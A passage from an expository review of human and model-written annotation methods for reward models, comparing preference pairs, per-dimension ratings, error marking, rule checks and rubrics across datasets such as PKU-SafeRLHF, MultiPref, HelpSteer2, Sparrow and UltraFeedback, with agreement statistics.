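Response A in the running example would probably be rated moderate, because secretly monitoring someone's phone can be a crime. Most unsafe responses are moderate, so annotators often can't tell from severity alone which of two unsafe responses is worse and still have to compare them. In one published pair, both responses explain how to break into a government database using deceptive emails, and both are severe. Annotators judged the more detailed response both more helpful and more harmful.

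#### A different definition of helpfulness

PKU-SafeRLHF still separates helpfulness from safety, but it makes accuracy the most important part of helpfulness. Annotators then consider how much relevant information a response contains, how concise it is and how well it follows the instructions. If neither response answers the question correctly, they mark the pair as invalid.

"Helpfulness" therefore means different things in the two datasets. Suppose the instructions in response A look convincing but would not work. BeaverTails annotators could still rank A first for helpfulness, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF annotators should mark it down. A developer who merged the two datasets would train one reward model on two definitions of helpfulness.

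One published example shows how hard it is to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The first response suggests paying through an intermediary and having the official sign a non-disclosure agreement. The second warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators preferred the second response on both dimensions.

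The labels would be the same under either of two explanations. The annotators may have thought the bribery plan was a bad plan, since a signed agreement is itself evidence, or the harm in the first response may have influenced their judgement of its helpfulness.

#### Help from GPT-4

Ji and colleagues found that human labels were inconsistent even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 assist the annotators. It first recommended a safety label for each question-answer pair and wrote a short critique. Annotators read both before making their own judgements. GPT-4 then checked 20% of each finished batch, with a required pass rate of 80%. Human inspectors checked another 10% and researchers 5% to 10%, both with a required pass rate of 85%.

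Crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 on 82.3% of labels and with the researchers on 83.8%. These figures are much higher than those for the BeaverTails comparisons, but they combine all the kinds of label and describe agreement between groups with different roles rather than between two crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had also read GPT-4's opinion before giving their own, so any two who accepted the same mistaken critique would agree with each other and with GPT-4.

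The critiques could also make the ratings on different dimensions less independent. The published screenshot of the annotation tool shows a paragraph on why a response is unethical on the same screen as the scale for rating its helpfulness. That paragraph gives the annotator a stronger hint than the one-word label in BeaverTails.

#### Separate and overall preferences on the same pairs

PKU-SafeRLHF has about 166,800 pairs of responses with preference labels. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and also gave an overall preference after weighing the two. In the paper's illustration, a user asks for the most effective poisons. One response begins to answer and the other refuses. The answer is more helpful, but the refusal is safer and is preferred overall.

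With all three labels on the same pair, researchers can see which dimension prevailed when the two conflicted.

### Four annotators per pair in MultiPref

MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, adds truthfulness as a separate dimension. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts compare each pair for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then give an overall preference and explain their choice.

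Most studies of agreement in MultiPref use the overall preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting makes large disagreements count for more than small ones. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs.

Jha also tested whether the labels depend on who the annotators are. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even on these relatively easy pairs, the experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Averaging over more annotators would therefore not remove all the disagreement, because the result would still depend on the mix of experts and crowdworkers.

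People might disagree about which response is better overall because they weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness differently, even though they agree on how the responses compare on each. If so, separate labels for each quality would be much more consistent than overall ones. Or they might disagree about which response is more helpful, truthful or harmless.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) helps to tell these apart. It analyzes pairs in which one response was better on at least one dimension and worse on none. Such a response should win overall, however much weight a person gives to each dimension. Pan, Xia and colleagues used this rule to predict each annotator's overall preference, first from the annotator's own dimension labels and then from the average labels of the other annotators.

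On 2,707 comparisons, the annotators' own labels gave the wrong winner 0.6% of the time. With the other annotators' labels, the error rate rose to 28.8%. The method works for any positive weights, so the annotators must have disagreed about the dimensions themselves, not just how to weight them. Averaging the other annotators' labels doesn't explain the increase either, since the gap was about as large when Pan and colleagues used just one other annotator's labels.

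Asking about each dimension separately didn't remove most of the disagreement in MultiPref, and the analysis doesn't show which of the three dimensions caused it. The very low error rate for annotators' own labels could mean that they judged each dimension carefully and then combined those judgments, or that they picked a favourite response and filled in the other answers to match.

### Ties and strength of preference

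Ties are probably more common when annotators judge one dimension at a time. For example, two soup recipes may be equally harmless even if one is clearly more helpful. The three datasets differ in how they handle ties and the strength of a preference.

| Dataset | If two responses seem equal | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Annotators add a note or mark the ranking "very uncertain" | Not recorded, but annotators rate their confidence from 0 to 3 |
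| PKU-SafeRLHF | Annotators choose 0, or withdraw a pair that is nearly identical | From 1 to 3 in either direction, on each dimension |
| MultiPref | Annotators choose a tie | Slight or clear |

If annotators can't record a tie, they have to guess when two responses seem equal, and a reward model will train on the guess as if it were a real preference. But the basic Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner, so researchers often discard ties. Kaufmann and colleagues did so when they trained reward models on MultiPref, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also excluded ties. Both used the overall preferences.

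Discarding ties on a single dimension could do more damage than discarding ties on overall preference. A tie on harmlessness shows that two responses should get similar harmlessness scores, even if one is much longer or more detailed. A reward model trained only on pairs with a clear difference is not trained on this evidence. One alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each response, which pushes their scores together during training.

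Ties also affect measurements of agreement. When the two experts disagree about a MultiPref pair, there is no majority, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing a label. Jha applied several rules to the same annotations from the full dataset. When every split counted as a tie, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. When the rule favoured the first response if either annotator had chosen it, the figure was 29.8%.

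Preference strength is different from confidence. An annotator can be certain that one response is only slightly better, for example because the two are identical except for a spelling mistake. Preference strength is also different from the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model, which reflects how many people prefer a response, not how much they prefer it. If nearly everyone picks the version without the spelling mistake, it will get a much higher score even though the improvement is tiny.

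Recording the strength of preference on each dimension could therefore help developers distinguish serious conflicts from trivial ones. In the running example, A might be 3 points more helpful and B 3 points safer. In another pair, one response might be 3 points more helpful and only 1 point less safe. But the scales have no common unit, so a 3-point difference in helpfulness does not necessarily balance a 3-point difference in harmlessness.

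Annotators may also differ in what they mean by "slight" and "clear". Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether these labels improve a reward model. Their method ranks comparisons by strength, then trains the model to give larger score differences to stronger preferences. To allow for differences between annotators, they ranked each annotator's comparisons separately. They repeated the experiment 30 times and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

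Using annotators' stated strength of preference raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which could easily have been chance. Measuring strength instead by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points. This version also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons, although each comparison needed several annotators. For overall preferences, asking more people was therefore more informative than asking one person how strongly they felt. Nobody has yet shown whether this holds for a single dimension, where an annotator has fewer qualities to weigh and might use the scale more consistently.

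## Rating or marking each response on its own

Because a comparison doesn't show whether either response is good, some developers have annotators judge each response by itself. Annotators can rate it on a scale, mark its errors, or decide whether it breaks a particular rule.

### Rating scales in HelpSteer2

For the five HelpSteer2 dimensions, Wang and colleagues gave annotators a written description, called an anchor, of each score from 0 to 4. Shortened, the anchors for the ends and the middle of each scale are:

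| Dimension | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Not useful at all | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal | Extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Completely wrong, or doesn't attempt the task | A mixture of right and wrong information | Completely right, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | A little unclear, with some contradictions | Perfectly clear and consistent |
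| Complexity | A child could understand it | Someone with a high school education could understand it | Only an expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Average length for the request | Very long or detailed for the request |

Higher scores are better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Complexity and verbosity scores only describe the response, and the best score depends on the request. When Wang and colleagues used these dimensions to steer a language model, they aimed for scores of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity.

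The annotation worked as follows.

1. The annotator reads a prompt and skips it if it is unsuitable, for example because it contains personal information or requires coding skills.
2. The annotator rates one response on all five dimensions, then the other response to the same prompt. Seeing both helps to keep the scores consistent, because a much better response should get a much higher score. The annotator also ticks boxes for particular faults, such as missing information, and marks each response as safe or unsafe.
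3. At least three people annotate each response. If their helpfulness scores differ by more than 2 points, two more people annotate it, and the researchers keep the three annotations that agree best.
4. Reviewers check every annotation at least twice. The data-labelling company removes annotations by people who consistently disagree with the others.
5. The researchers drop a prompt and both its responses if the helpfulness scores for either response still differ by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the samples.

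Altogether, the filtering removed about half of all annotations. The project needed about 1,000 annotators for a dataset of 21,362 responses.

The same response can score very differently on different dimensions. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and the response blames a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It scores 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness, but 3 for coherence because it is easy to follow. In the running example, response A explains how to secretly read a partner's messages. The helpfulness anchors don't mention harm, so A could score 4 for helpfulness and still fail the safety check.

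The first HelpSteer dataset used a simpler procedure. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate four responses to each prompt, scoring each response independently of the others. They argued that ratings scale better than comparisons. Ten responses, for example, need only ten ratings but form 45 pairs. The saving is smaller if annotators rank the responses, since a ranking doesn't require a separate judgement of every pair.

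Only one annotator rated each response in the first HelpSteer dataset. This was cheap, but there were no other ratings to offset a careless one, and the researchers could not measure how often annotators agreed.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the differences between two annotators' scores with the differences expected by chance:

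κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two annotators' scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing each of the first annotator's scores with a randomly chosen score from the second. As with the MultiPref figure, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Because differences are squared, a 4-point difference counts 16 times as much as a 1-point difference.

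If two annotators rate ten responses, agreeing on eight and differing by 1 point on the other two, their kappa still depends on how varied the scores are.

| | Scores spread evenly | Nearly all scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from each annotator | Two each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Nine 4s and one 3 |
| Responses with the same score | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average squared difference | 0.2 | 0.2 |
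| Expected by chance | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| Kappa | 0.95 | −0.11 |

In the right-hand column, each annotator gave a single 3, but to different responses. They agreed about as often as they would have by assigning their scores at random, so kappa is slightly below zero even though they never differed by more than a point.

This helps to explain the figures for HelpSteer2.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
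|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so most responses scored near the top. Complexity and verbosity scores clustered lower on the scale, but they also varied much less than helpfulness scores. A rough calculation from the kappas and the published standard deviations suggests that two annotators typically differed by a little less than a point on every dimension, and so were not much worse at rating coherence than helpfulness. The responses differed less in coherence, which still leaves a reward model less to learn from.

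The improvements after the initial collection included clearer guidelines, for example on whether coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation. But some of the increase in kappa comes from selection. If five annotators score a response 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, the researchers keep 3, 4 and 4, which removes the disagreement from the data. The final filter used only helpfulness scores, and it raised kappa most for helpfulness and for correctness, which is closely correlated with it. The figure of 0.791 therefore measures agreement in the cleaned dataset, not agreement about helpfulness in general. Wang and colleagues allowed differences of up to 2 points partly because they recognised that some disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

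The single ratings in the first HelpSteer may have been about as noisy as the initial HelpSteer2 ratings, since HelpSteer2's guidelines were based mainly on those of the first HelpSteer.

### Marking errors in Fine-Grained RLHF

A correctness score of 2 shows that a response is partly wrong, but not which part. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the errors in the response, a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF.

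The task was to answer a factual question using several Wikipedia passages. The researchers trained T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 example answers, then had it answer about 3,350 more questions. Fifteen crowdworkers, chosen from about 70 who took a qualification test, read one response to each question and marked any errors of three kinds.

- Relevance: the worker highlights any text that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
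- Factuality: the worker highlights any text that contradicts the passages or that the passages don't support. Workers don't check text that they have already marked as a relevance error.
- Completeness: the worker marks sentences in the passages that contain information missing from the response.

The worker then rewrites the response to correct all errors. Three-quarters of the responses were incomplete. Of the highlighted errors, 76% concerned relevance and 24% factuality, but the factuality figure excludes any false statements in text that workers had already marked as irrelevant.

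Two workers annotated the same 300 responses. They often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but usually agreed on whether a larger stretch of text contained one. The researchers therefore used a different unit of text for each dimension.

| Dimension | Unit | Agreement | Training data | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 15,438 parts, 48% with an error | 69.6% |
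| Factuality | Sentence | 92% | 5,011 sentences, 32% with an error | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole response | 85% | 6,821 pairs of responses | 70.9% |

These agreement figures don't account for chance agreement. Two workers who each randomly labeled 75% of responses incomplete would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% agreement on completeness corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

#### Three reward models from the marks

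The relevance and factuality reward models are classifiers. The relevance model reads the question and the response and predicts whether each part of a sentence contains a relevance error. The factuality model also reads the passages, and predicts whether each whole sentence contains a factual error. Its training data leaves out sentences with only a relevance error, because workers had not checked that text for factual errors. Treating those sentences as correct would have trained the model to classify some false statements as true.

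The completeness model learns from comparisons that no person made. The researchers matched each part of the worker's corrected response to the most similar sentence in the passages, to list the sentences a complete answer should draw on. The SFT model then wrote four new responses, which the researchers matched to the passages in the same way and paired up. In each pair, the response whose matched sentences overlapped more with the list won. They trained the completeness model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

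During reinforcement learning, the policy gets a reward at the end of each unit of text. In one illustration, a user asks whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The first sentence of the response is a false claim that it takes longer, and the second is a correct explanation that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, the second gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the whole response gets +0.3 for completeness. An overall reward model would give one score at the end, without showing which sentence was wrong.

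#### What the marks improved

For comparison, the same workers gave overall preferences between pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a second policy on those preferences. Each kind of annotation took about six minutes per question.

The policy trained with three reward models made fewer relevance and factual errors than the one trained on overall preferences. Out of 200 test questions, workers judged its answers more complete on 39 and less complete on 19, with ties on the rest. They preferred its answers overall on 61 questions and the other policy's on 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for improvement on particular dimensions than for better answers overall.

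Training on overall preferences had an uneven effect. It greatly reduced factual errors, but relevance errors became more common than in the SFT model.

Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time. Without the relevance model, responses became about 75% longer because the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the factuality model, the policy tended to answer directly without using the passages, and often made things up. So the policy learned something from each set of marks that it did not learn from the others.

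Fine-Grained RLHF both separates the dimensions and shows where the errors are. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that locating errors helps by itself. The researchers trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using the same automatic toxicity classifier either once per response or after every sentence. The most toxic of four sampled responses to each prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward per response, and 0.081 with a reward after every sentence. Toxicity was the only dimension, so separating dimensions can't explain why rewards after every sentence worked better. Some of the gain in question answering probably also came from locating the errors.

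The method suits tasks where errors have a clear location and annotators have passages to check against. A developer would need new error categories for other tasks, such as giving advice or writing a story.

### Checking rules in Sparrow

An annotator can check a response against one rule instead of looking for every error. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used this approach to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 70 billion parameters that could search the web. They wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and broke these goals down into 23 short rules. Examples include "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Other rules forbid Sparrow from claiming to have a body or repeating itself unnecessarily.

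The researchers collected preferences and rule labels in separate tasks.

- In the preference task, a rater reads an unfinished conversation and picks the best of several ways to continue it.
- In the rule task, a rater sees one rule and tries to get Sparrow to break it. The rater then judges whether Sparrow did so, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers drop the "unsure" answers and reduce the rest to "break" or "follow".

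The rule task produced 14,576 conversations. Each label covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which of Sparrow's replies broke the rule.

The researchers used the data from each task to train a different type of reward model. The preference models score possible replies. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can cover all 23 rules.

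Mixing the two kinds of label would have lost information, because people don't always prefer the response that follows the rules. Many of the preference raters had never done the rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that these raters sometimes picked rule-breaking replies without realising it. When they trained a policy only on preferences, people liked its replies more, but it broke more rules. In 8% of conversations, the finished Sparrow, trained on both kinds of label, broke the rule that raters were trying to make it break.

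#### Specific rules and a general one

Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules work better than a general rule against harmful statements. Raters held 1,078 conversations with an earlier model. About half the conversations targeted a specific rule, and the rest targeted the general one. Other raters then checked every conversation against all the harm rules, with two raters for each rule.

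The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.37 when raters judged whether a conversation broke the general rule, and 0.53 when the researchers combined the labels for specific rules into one judgement of whether it broke any of them. Narrow questions therefore made the labels more consistent, as Ji and colleagues had found with the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails. Agreement was still low for some subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

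Training on the specific labels also produced a better classifier. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, the rule model ranked them correctly 85% of the time. A general safety classifier, trained on the same conversations but labelled only for whether Sparrow had broken any rule, was correct 77% of the time. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The two models had different designs, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

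The main weakness of specific rules is that they leave gaps. About 3% of the conversations targeting the general rule revealed harms that no specific rule covered. Sparrow's specific rules cover threats, insults, stereotypes and medical advice, among other things, but not helping someone spy on a partner, so only the general rule would apply to Response A in the running example.

### How ratings differ from comparisons

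Ratings can be compared across prompts, but scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model can't. Suppose a reward model gives response y to prompt x the score r(x, y), and we add any function of the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Adding an offset f(x) that depends only on the prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt and the offset cancels out. So a soup recipe that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a travel plan that scores 2, since the recipe prompt may just have a higher offset. Wang and colleagues gave this as one reason for training their HelpSteer2 reward models to predict the ratings directly.

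The advantage depends on annotators using the scale in the same way, and they often don't. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people judged aesthetic quality both by rating and by comparison. On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator used the two extreme scores 10% of the time, and another used them 81% of the time. Comparisons also varied, with some annotators never choosing a tie and others choosing one for up to a quarter of pairs. But the rankings from comparisons were more similar across annotators.

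HelpSteer2's procedure reduces this problem within a prompt. If a strict annotator scores both responses a point too low, the difference between them is still right. The error remains when a developer compares responses to different prompts, which is where ratings are supposed to have the advantage. Anchors and multiple annotators reduce the error but can't eliminate it.

*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, points out that comparisons are noisiest when two items are nearly tied, while ratings are noisiest when an item falls between two scores.

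Annotators can also compare two responses side by side and still mark each one separately. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested this for translation errors. For the two best translation systems, annotators agreed more when they marked errors in both translations side by side than when they marked each translation alone. For other pairs of systems, the best format depended on the languages. In the evaluation of *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, could label common faults, and then chose the better response.

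Researchers have also compared the formats using language models as annotators, with conflicting results. In *MENLO* (2025), models graded responses more accurately when they saw both responses to a prompt, even though they had a detailed description of each grade. *AIR* (2025) found that scoring responses one at a time produced better training data than comparing them.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) suggests one reason for the conflict. Neither ratings nor comparisons were consistently better in that study, partly because many models gave every response the same score. When models did vary their scores, ratings sometimes matched human judgements clearly better than comparisons did.

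### Turning ratings into pairs

Developers can convert ratings into comparisons if they want to use a training method based on comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) sets out the usual rule, under which the response with the higher rating wins and equal ratings make a tie.

Wang and colleagues turned the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 into preference pairs to train a policy with DPO. They discarded ties, nearly 30% of the pairs, even though annotators had rated both responses in each. This left 7,221 of about 10,150 training pairs.

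Another example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines shows how each dimension applies to two responses. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No", and the other gives the same answer in a full sentence.

| Dimension | "No" | Full sentence | Result as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 | "No" wins |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 | Tie |
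| Coherence | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 | The sentence is more complex |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 | The sentence is more verbose |

If the developer discards ties, they remove this pair from the correctness and coherence datasets and lose the information that both responses were excellent. Ties on coherence are probably very common in HelpSteer2, since most responses score near the top. For complexity and verbosity, a higher score doesn't mean a better response, so the developer has to decide which direction to reward or not use those pairs as preferences.

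Converting ratings into pairs also removes the size of each difference. A pair rated 4 and 0 becomes the same training example as a pair rated 4 and 3, or one rated 1 and 0. A developer can keep the size as a measure of preference strength, but the pairs still won't show whether the ratings were high or low.

Converted ratings may also contradict direct comparisons of the same responses. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate items, such as videos of robots carrying out tasks, and also compare them in pairs. In 20.15% of pairs, the item with the lower rating won the comparison. The comparisons agreed better with human judgements, so the researchers treated them as correct and changed the ratings as little as possible to remove the contradictions. For example, if a video rated 2 beat one rated 3, both ratings became 2.5, which the researchers rounded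 up to 3. This removed the contradiction, but the tied ratings no longer showed which video was better.

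## Dimension labels written by language models

Rating four responses on four dimensions takes 16 judgements per prompt, and a language model can make them quickly and cheaply. Since 2023, developers have used models to score responses, write the scoring criteria, and convert people's written comments into labels.

### UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 255,864 responses to 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 to write the responses. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

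- Instruction-following: whether the response does what the prompt asks.
- Truthfulness: whether it fits the prompt and the facts, and doesn't contradict itself.
- Honesty: whether it expresses the right amount of doubt.
- Helpfulness: whether it gives useful and correct information.

To make the scores more consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of each score and showed it all four responses to a prompt together. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for every score.

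In an example on the dataset's Hugging Face page, a user asks for ideas for a family trip to Cairo with little walking but some adventure sports. One response suggests the pyramids, camel rides, rafting on the Nile and diving in the Red Sea. GPT-4 gave this response 2 for instruction-following, because it didn't consider what each family member needed, and 3 on the other dimensions. GPT-4's reasons for the truthfulness and honesty scores both mention the rafting and diving, so the same mistake counted against the response in both.

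Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores, which gives the Cairo response 2.75, and trained one reward model on the averages instead of one for each dimension. The dataset still includes the separate scores for developers who want to use them.

The dataset has several known faults. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score, this time judging one response at a time. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, identified about 2,000 problematic examples, in which a response could have a very negative critique but an overall score of 10, the maximum. Argilla trained its chat model, Notus, using the dimension scores instead of the overall scores. The prompts include the questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthfulness, so TruthfulQA is not a fair test of models trained on the dataset.

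None of the four dimensions covers harm, which is a more basic problem. In the running example, response A could score highly on all four even though it helps the user spy on a partner. *Helpful or Safe?* examined a popular version of UltraFeedback that reduces the scores to one winner and one loser per prompt. On 500 random pairs, two general-purpose reward models picked the same winner as the dataset 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A safety scorer trained on BeaverTails data did so only 45.2% of the time, slightly less often than chance. The labels therefore seem to favour helpfulness when it conflicts with safety. But Cui and colleagues did not set out to include conversations about safety, so many of the prompts were probably unlike those used to train the safety scorer.

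### Grading helpfulness and safety in BeaverTails-V

For PKU-SafeRLHF, people made the final judgements after reading GPT-4's opinion. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to have had GPT-4o write the labels itself for BeaverTails-V, a dataset of questions about images. They don't say so outright, but they justify their labelling by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators. People filtered the images, and experts judged how harmful each one was.

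The published grading instructions use a scale from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and from −3 to 3 for harmlessness. Applied to the running example, they would give roughly these grades:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains in detail how to read the messages | 3 | −2 |
| B: declines and suggests talking to the partner | 1 | 1 |
| C: refuses without explanation | 0 | 0 |

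Zero has a fixed meaning on the harmlessness scale, unlike on a Bradley-Terry scale. A bare refusal always gets 0, so a model can't earn a high harmlessness grade just by refusing, whereas it probably could with Anthropic's early data. The grader also has to pick a winner on each dimension.

The instructions tell the grader to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, but this doesn't always work. In one published case, a user asks how to bypass the security measures shown in an image. One response briefly names phishing, malware and software vulnerabilities, then warns that using them is illegal. The other gives detailed advice on strong passwords and software updates. The grader judged the password advice more helpful, "even though it does not directly address the user's question". The harm in the first response or the length of the second may have influenced the grader.

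GPT-4o also judged the finished models, which makes such errors hard to detect. If GPT-4o favours long answers both when labelling the data and when judging the results, a policy that learns to write longer answers will appear to have improved.

### Predicting another model's scores

A developer who needs scores for millions of responses can train a small model to predict a larger model's scores. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this for the five HelpSteer2 dimensions, using GPT-5.4's scores from 0 to 9 instead of the dataset's human ratings.

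Their training alternates between two phases. In the first, a model with 4 billion parameters answers a prompt and predicts its own five scores, and reinforcement learning rewards both good answers and accurate predictions. In the second, the researchers replace the predictions with GPT-5.4's scores and train the model only on those scores, not on the text of the answer. They repeat the two phases 15 times, with only about 160 different examples in total.

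Average prediction error fell by between 0.25 and 0.66 points, depending on the benchmark, and the quality of the answers stayed the same or improved slightly. Even before this training, the model predicted the scores much better than chance when given a few examples in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the ability to judge these qualities and needed little data to bring it out. The method needs no new human ratings, but the model learns to predict GPT-5.4's ratings, which may differ from people's.

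### A checklist for each prompt

A fixed dimension such as correctness has to suit every prompt, so its definition is necessarily general. A rubric is a checklist written for a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight, to train models directly. The reward for a response is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) / (sum of all the weights)

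Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding common mistakes, called pitfalls, have a weight of 0.9. A short rubric for the question about the partner's messages might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not explain how to read the messages secretly | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a way to deal with the underlying worry | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
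| Mentions that secret monitoring may be illegal | 0.3 | No | No | No |
| Avoids shaming the user | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Whoever writes a prompt's rubric decides how much harmlessness counts for that prompt. With a separate dataset for each dimension, developers can postpone that decision until they combine the rewards. Building a harmlessness dataset from rubrics would also require sorting thousands of different criteria by dimension.

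Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer to each. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the policy's responses during training, so there was no separate reward model. They got better results when GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10 than when they added up the weights of the criteria a response met.

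They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| How GPT-4o-mini scored responses during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One score, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| One score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
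| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model was given a good answer before writing the rubric.

In a related experiment, using one rubric for every prompt worked less well than writing a rubric for each prompt. This suggests that a few fixed dimensions miss things that matter for particular requests. However, the shared rubric also weighted all its criteria equally, which may explain some of the difference.

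Researchers have since extended the approach. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses guidance from subject experts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to exploit the gap between how well models write answers and how well they check them. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions, which worked better together than either did alone.

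### Yes-or-no labels from human comments

People can also supply the criteria by writing comments, without filling in a form for each criterion. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, used an existing dataset of short comments that more than 7,000 annotators had written on responses to 40,821 prompts. It converted the comments into labels in three steps.

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads a comment and lists the qualities it mentions. It marks each as met, not met or partly met, and quotes the words that support this. If a comment praises some code but asks for inline comments, one label is "includes inline comments: no".
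2. The researchers drop any label whose quotation doesn't match the comment. They also drop qualities that are only partly met, because people mean different things by "partly", and "helpfulness", because the annotators used it for overall quality.
3. They keep a label only if all the other annotators of that response mentioned a similar quality. This was by far the strictest filter. Of 1.2 million initial labels, only about 100,000 remained.

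The labels cover 1,414 different qualities, with clarity, accuracy and relevance among the most common. The reward model takes the name of a quality as input along with the prompt and response, much as Sparrow's rule model took the text of a rule. A developer can therefore score responses on a particular quality without training a new model. Reward models trained this way outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on similar data.

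Three volunteers checked 126 extracted labels against the original comments, and a majority agreed with 88.9% of the labels. The third filter makes the labels more reliable but also removes real faults that only one annotator noticed.

### One reward model per dimension in LexReward

Most of the methods above produce one score or use a single model for every quality. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to define three dimensions of Chinese legal writing and built a separate preference dataset and reward model for each.

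- Style: whether the response reads like a real court judgment. A program compares five features, such as sentence length and the frequency of legal terms, with those of authentic judgments.
- Element: whether the response covers the right people, facts, laws and conclusions. A language model scores each of the four from 0 to 1, and the researchers average the scores.
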